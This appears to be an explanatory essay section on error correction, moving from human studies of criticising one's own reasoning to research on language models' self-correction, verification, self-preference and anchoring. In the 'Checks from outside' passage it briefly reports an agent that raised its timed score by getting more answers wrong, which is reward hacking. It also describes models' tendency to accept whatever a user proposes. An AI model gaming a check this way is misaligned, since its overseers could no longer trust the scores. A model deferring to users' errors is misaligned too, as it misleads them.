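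People miss errors alone that they catch in discussion, perhaps because they judge other people's arguments more critically than their own. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked participants to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. The researchers then showed them some of these explanations again, but presented one of each participant's own as someone else's. Among participants who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong than if it was right.

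These participants knew enough to find the mistake and were able to change the answer, but they had not examined their own reasoning as critically as they examined other people's. The experiment used short logical puzzles with correct answers, so criticism may be less useful in disputes about politics or hiring. Still, the result suggests a simple check for any written judgment, which is to have someone else read it before acting on it.

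A critic helps less if she shares the author's mistake, and one who is only playing a role may be easy to dismiss. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more original ideas when one member really disagreed than when one had been told to argue the other side.

### Can people rely on themselves?

Kahneman, who had studied biases for four decades, doubted that people could do much about their own. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he wrote that his intuitive judgments were still about as prone to overconfidence as before, although he had become better at recognizing situations where errors are likely. He also thought people recognize other people's mistakes more easily than their own. He therefore expected more from organizations, which work more slowly and can require their members to follow procedures.

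The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argued in 2013 that people cannot rely on themselves to improve how they form beliefs. Roughly, his argument is:

1. People are often biased, and they need special methods to correct this.
2. They will use these methods only if they think they need them.
3. Because they underestimate their own biases, they often think they don't.
4. So they will often fail to use the methods unless someone else makes them.

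The argument is about motivation, so better methods alone would not answer it. Goldberg's clinicians support it, since they had a more accurate formula available and still trusted their own judgment. But 316 of the 318 business students in Paris volunteered for the training, which is hard to square with the argument. The school had, however, presented the game as a way to become a better manager, which a person can want without admitting to any bias. It had also found the game, paid for it and arranged the sessions, and people may accept help they would not have looked for.

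Training can also weaken the third premise. Among the students in Paris tested for the bias blind spot, those who had already played the game had a smaller blind spot than those who had not (*d* = 0.50). This comparison with untrained people also supports the earlier laboratory result, though the same reservation applies because the students chose their own dates.

Kahneman's doubts are harder to dismiss. The strongest evidence that training changes unprompted decisions comes from one experiment without random assignment, and most of the trained students in it still chose wrongly. The forecasters improved more reliably, but they knew that every question called for a probability and that someone would score their answers. People seem able to learn a method and use it when they recognize that it applies, but Kahneman thought they would usually fail to recognize this.

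A person can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a procedure before she has a judgment to defend. Ms. Green, the law firm partner, could commit now to grading the next applicants' written work without seeing their names. She can see the reason for this if she accepts that interviewers are often biased, even if she never notices herself being unfair. But she still has to keep to the grades when an applicant impresses her more in person than his work did, and Goldberg's clinicians show how hard that can be.

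## How well AI systems correct their own errors

Many people in Trouche's experiment rejected their own arguments when they thought the arguments were someone else's. Researchers can run a similar experiment on a language model by writing an error into its output and letting it continue as if it had made the error itself.

Such experiments test intrinsic self-correction, in which an AI model revises its own output without outside feedback. For example, a model might reread its solution to a maths problem and change the answer. Rewriting code after running it and getting an error message does not count, because the error message is outside feedback.

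In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models had trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and revision often made them less accurate. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction worked mainly where a model had reliable outside feedback or a lot of extra training. The same year, Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models were bad at finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often fix it once told where it was.

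Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before answering, by rewarding correct final answers. These models often appear to correct themselves, writing "Wait" partway through a solution and going back to change something. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that most of these apparent checks have little effect on the final answer.

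### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In Tsui's example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and either adds that the answer is 3 or leaves the question as it is, in which case Tsui begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3". The model corrects the error in the user's message but ends its own reply without correcting it.

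The self-correction blind spot is a model's failure to fix an error in its own output that it fixes when a user presents it. Tsui measures it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's output}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when an error is in the user's message, but only 20% of the time when the same error is in its own output, it has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in its success rate.

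Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, from the generation of Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 (2024 and 2025). Their average accuracy was:

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's output | Error in the model's output, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 grade-school maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
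| 448 harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, without training. Two commercial models also had blind spots, of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025).

In Tsui's experiment, errors in the user's message differ from errors in the model's own output in both whose they are and where they appear in the conversation, since the user's message comes just before the model's turn to reply. The design cannot separate these two differences, so Tsui makes a narrower claim than that models go easy on their own work, as people do.

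Every question in the test came with an error, so these figures measure only how often models repaired errors, not how often "Wait" would make them abandon a right answer. An instruction that doubled both rates would score very well on this test.

### Errors that models make themselves

The blind spot looks much less important for errors that models make on their own. Tsui showed three 2024 models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), their own wrong answers as if a user had written them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the type of question.

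These percentages differ so much from 64.5% because they measure something different. Tsui's planted errors are often in problems the model can solve, such as 1 + 1, so it has the knowledge to fix them. The natural errors are ones the model made and did not correct, often because the problem was too hard for it. Its accuracy on them was zero to begin with, so the formula would give a blind spot of 100% even if the model could fix only one error in a thousand. Tsui therefore reports the share of natural errors the model could fix.

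So the models demonstrably had the knowledge to fix between 4 and 11 of every 100 such errors. This is a lower bound, since a model might also fail to use what it knows when the error comes from a user. But it suggests that removing the blind spot would leave most of these small models' natural errors uncorrected.

### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that models learn from. People who write example answers rarely include a false start and its correction. In five widely used collections of ordinary training examples, the median response contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words.

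If the training examples cause the blind spot, training on different examples should reduce it. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,306 pieces of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of these examples were about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it probably learned a general habit of correcting errors rather than new facts.

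A blind spot can also shrink because a model gets worse at correcting users' errors, which explains a small part of the change. On the grade-school problems, the model's accuracy after a user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, while its accuracy after an error in its own output rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

Tsui also changed the behavior without changing the words or retraining the model. A language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Tsui averaged the difference between these numbers in the two conditions, then subtracted a multiple of that average while the model processed an error in its own output. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while adjustments of the same size in a random direction never raised it above 2.8%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the numbers in the direction Tsui had found, so the word probably works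 in some other way.

Reasoning models in Tsui's tests had a small blind spot or none, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own output. Ordinary models could almost match them when the word "Wait" was added. After an error in its own output, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% without "Wait" and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model based on V3, scored 90.8%. Reasoning training may therefore help partly by teaching a model to use abilities it already has.

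### When checking does more harm than good

A fair test of self-correction has to include right answers, because most of a good model's answers are right. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on eight open models, with questions on mathematics, science and common sense. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, were released in 2024 and 2025, and had 3 to 120 billion parameters.

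Each model writes its solution one step at a time and then judges whether the answer is right. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first bad step, goes back to the step before, and continues from there. It repeats this until it accepts an answer, fails to find a bad step, or runs out of rounds.

The researchers compared a single check per round with three ways of combining nine checks. The last column of the table applies the earlier break-even formula, *p*/(*p* + *q*), to their results.

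| When the model revises | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Repair rate | Damage rate | Helps only if initial accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check finds a fault | 68.3% | 66.9% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Any of nine does | 94.6% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 21.4% | 27% |
| Most of nine do | 70.2% | 69.9% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 33% |
| All nine do | 34.7% | 94.6% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 37% |

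If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and then checked its answers once, it would correct about 2 wrong answers and change about 7 right answers to wrong ones. Stricter rules don't solve the problem, because they prevent corrections as well as new errors. These rates are averages over eight models and six sets of questions, so the point at which corrections and new errors balance could be quite different for any one model.

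The models flagged most of their wrong answers but corrected few of them. Knowing that an answer is wrong is often not enough to find the right one, especially on a hard problem.

In later rounds of checking, the models flagged a larger share of both the wrong answers and the right ones. This may partly be a selection effect, since an answer reaches a later round only if the model has already rejected one or more attempts. Either way, each further round gives the model another chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

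Samanta and colleagues found that when the model rejected an answer but could not find the bad step, 51.3% of initially right answers ended up wrong. When it ran out of revision rounds, 77.4% did. They added a simple rule that makes the system go back to its first answer in both situations. With this rule, revision raised overall accuracy in nearly every round, and the method beat two older self-correction methods on every model except the smallest.

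The reported net gain of 3.9% is misleading. When the model ended by accepting its answer, it had corrected 6.4% of wrong answers and made 2.5% of right ones wrong, and the gain is the difference between these two rates. But they are percentages of different groups. If 80 of 100 answers were right at the start, the model would have corrected about one answer and made two wrong. The figures for overall accuracy don't have this problem.

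The models did much better, with gains of 20–40%, when an answer key determined which solutions to revise. With the key, the system never revises a right answer, so even repeated guessing can only help. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from trying again rather than from understanding the mistake. Still, the models succeeded two to four times as often when they restarted before the first bad step as when they restarted after it. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of finding the first bad step, because that step may be hardest to find in the harder problems.

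### Learning to check

If models are bad at judging their own answers, developers could train them to do it better. Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024, to judge whether their own solutions to maths problems were right. A model earned a reward only when its judgment agreed with an answer key. Half of the solutions it judged were right and half were wrong, so it could not do well by approving everything.

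The researchers compared these models with others they had trained in the usual way, by rewarding correct solutions. They tested both kinds on six sets of maths problems and asked them to judge solutions written by another model.

| Parameters | Problems solved after training to solve | Problems solved after training to check | Judgments correct before training | Judgments correct after training to solve | Judgments correct after training to check |
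|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

On average, models that had learned only to check answers solved about as many problems as models that had learned to solve them, and they wrote less. The largest model used about 1,150 tokens per problem after learning to check, compared with about 4,460 after learning to solve. Some individual results differed widely, though. On one hard competition, the largest model solved 11.7% of problems after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve.

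Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at checking solutions. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but the largest judged another model's work almost as well after training to solve problems as after training to check solutions. At all three sizes, models that alternated between the two kinds of training solved more problems than models trained only to solve them. The largest model with alternating training solved 40.3% of the problems.

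The trained models can check their work without help, but they learned how from an answer key. Training used the key to correct their judgments thousands of times, much as the forecasters in the tournament were corrected using their scores.

Small models are also bad at writing hints that help them correct their own errors. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. They showed each model a problem it had got wrong, its own reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it for a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then tried the problem again with its hint. Overall accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, often because the model had begun to repeat itself or stray from the problem.

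Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot correct itself when shown the answer is unlikely to do so without it. But writing a useful hint is a different skill from correcting an error. A student may understand her mistake and still struggle to write a note that would help her next time without revealing the answer. They also measured the gain relative to the first attempt. Some second attempts would have succeeded without a hint, so the hints may have contributed less than 4.4 points.

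### Learning without an answer key

Developers would like models to keep improving on problems that have no answer key. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can improve by learning from its own verdicts. The model writes several solutions to a problem and judges each one repeatedly, without being told whether its verdicts are right. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those it approved and less likely to write solutions like those it rejected.

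Most of the experiments used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says, "B and I are both knaves." A knight could not say this, because it would be a lie, so A is a knave. Since his statement is false, B must be a knight. Puzzles with more people are harder, so the researchers could train a model on easy ones and test it on hard ones.

Gemma 3, a family of models that Google released in 2025, includes one with 4 billion parameters. It solved these shares of the puzzles:

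| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round with its own verdicts (2–3 people) | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts (2–3, then 4–5 people) | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Two rounds with an answer key (2–3, then 4–5 people) | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

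The model clearly improved by learning from its own verdicts, even on puzzles larger than any in its training. Its accuracy on the largest puzzles doubled, but it still got four out of five of them wrong. Further rounds of the same training brought smaller gains and sometimes losses.

The method depends on how well the model can judge and revise solutions. In another version, the model criticized its own solutions and rewrote them. This did not improve the results of a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, which often turned right solutions into wrong ones. A model with 12 billion parameters improved from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost as much as it did with an answer key (53.6%). But that comparison used only one round with the key. The 4-billion-parameter model gained considerably from a second round, and the 12-billion-parameter model might have too.

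Qi and colleagues think this training mostly makes a model more consistent. After training, the model was more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but hardly more likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts. It had learned to choose solutions it could already produce. Like majority voting, training on a model's own verdicts reduces random errors but can strengthen systematic ones, because the model also learns from the wrong answers it approves.

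The gains were smaller on ordinary maths problems, where the training questions had no automatic check on the answers. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on one test rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. The researchers suspect that the model approved too many plausible but flawed solutions, though the change in question type may also have mattered.

### Recognizing a wrong fact

A factual error differs from a failed puzzle because more reasoning may not reveal the missing fact. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compared how well models recall facts with how well they verify them. It tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, which are newer than those in the other studies.

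GPT 5.4, using little reasoning, correctly recalled the scores of basketball games from around 2013 about half the time. It was better at checking scores the researchers proposed, accepting 80% of the right ones and rejecting 88% of the wrong ones. So if two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking the model about each proposed score works better than asking it to recall the score. If its two answers are independent, it will accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither.

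The difference matters for self-correction because a model may be able to reject its own wrong answer without being able to replace it. It can then avoid the error only by answering "I don't know". The 88% figure may also be too high for self-correction, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model's own wrong scores are the ones it rates most plausible.

To find out how this gap arises, Davidson and colleagues trained smaller open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could recall it. When the researchers then trained them on a changed version of a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as true. A model in this state would approve an outdated answer when checking its own work.

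GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of the same problem with the American pop charts. They often rejected a random top-ten song as the holder of a given position, but were more likely to accept a song that had held it a week earlier or later.

### Biased judgments

A tendency to accept whatever a user proposes is a bias in the sense used here, because the errors lean in one direction. Davidson and colleagues measured it by comparing how often models accept right statements with how often they reject wrong ones. More reasoning increased the bias in GPT 5.4 and reduced it in Gemini 3, while overall verification accuracy stayed about the same. Developers therefore cannot assume that longer reasoning will remove a bias.

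Language models can also favor their own work. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Training models to better recognize their own writing made this self-preference stronger.

A model's preference for its own answers is reasonable if those answers are usually better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 on models from several families, using questions with checkable answers. Strong models' preference for their own answers was largely justified, because those answers were more often right. But when strong models were wrong, they favored their own answers more than weaker models did. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

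Studies of anchoring and framing have mostly used older models. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found that the estimates of GPT-4-generation models shifted towards irrelevant or misleading hints. Telling the models to ignore the hint, reason step by step or reflect on their answer was not enough to prevent this. Giving them hints from several different angles helped more. Warnings had also failed to prevent anchoring in the students who estimated the number of physicians in the phone book.

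In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues had more success by asking models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation to rewrite a question so that its wording would not bias the answer, and then to answer the new version. For example, a model could change a question about whether to reject a student into one about whether to admit or reject the student. This method, which resembles making a judgment afresh instead of adjusting an earlier one, reduced several biases, including framing.

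These results may not carry over to later models. A developer could test any new model for such biases by asking the same questions with and without an anchor, or by describing the same choice in two equivalent ways.

### Checks from outside

A short program can solve any puzzle about eight knights and knaves by trying all 256 combinations. It doesn't reason the way the language model does, so a convincing argument won't lead it to accept a wrong solution. Other outside checks include running a model's code on examples with known results and using a proof checker to test whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by accepted rules.

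With such a check, a model spoils fewer correct answers because it can leave alone any answer that passes, and it fixes more wrong ones because it can keep trying until an answer passes. In experiments by Samanta and colleagues, the same models that often made their answers worse by checking themselves improved substantially when they had an answer key.

Outside checks can miss errors too. A program may pass ten tests and fail on an eleventh input that nobody tried. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Training against a check can also teach a model to satisfy the check without doing the task, as happened with the agent that raised its timed score by getting more answers wrong.

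Practice with an outside check in one area also does not guarantee better judgment in others. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems for itself and learns from the results of running the code. Qi and colleagues found that a Qwen 2.5 model trained this way solved 5.1% of knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, compared with 18.1% for the standard version. A model can therefore learn to pass one kind of check and still be weak on another. The comparison cannot show that the method made the model worse, because the standard version, unlike the model that Absolute Zero started from, had already learned to follow instructions.

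Tsui suggests having one model pass its output to another, so that any errors are in the second model's input rather than its own output. This may remove the blind spot, but it does not supply missing knowledge. Two copies of a model are also likely to share its systematic errors, so a model with different training, or an ordinary program, would usually be a better critic.

### Which limits could training remove?

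Some of these failures clearly come from training. The same Llama 3.1 model could correct far more planted errors after a small amount of extra training, so its size and design had not prevented it from correcting them before. Davidson and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between recalling and verifying facts to the choice of data and training methods rather than to a fundamental limit of this type of model.

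The puzzle results also provide little evidence about what is possible in principle. Each puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, and 256 combinations are few enough to check one by one. The theorem that no automatic gate accepts all improvements and nothing else therefore cannot explain Gemma 3's failures, because it applies to the set of all possible programs, not to a short list of cases. A model that used a better method, or was allowed to write and run a program, could solve these puzzles without an answer key.

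Errors are harder to correct when the model lacks the relevant fact. Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 for winning lottery numbers from past years, which appear in few places and follow no pattern. If a model has not stored the number for a particular date, it cannot work it out by reasoning longer or checking its answer. It has to look the number up or reply that it doesn't have it.
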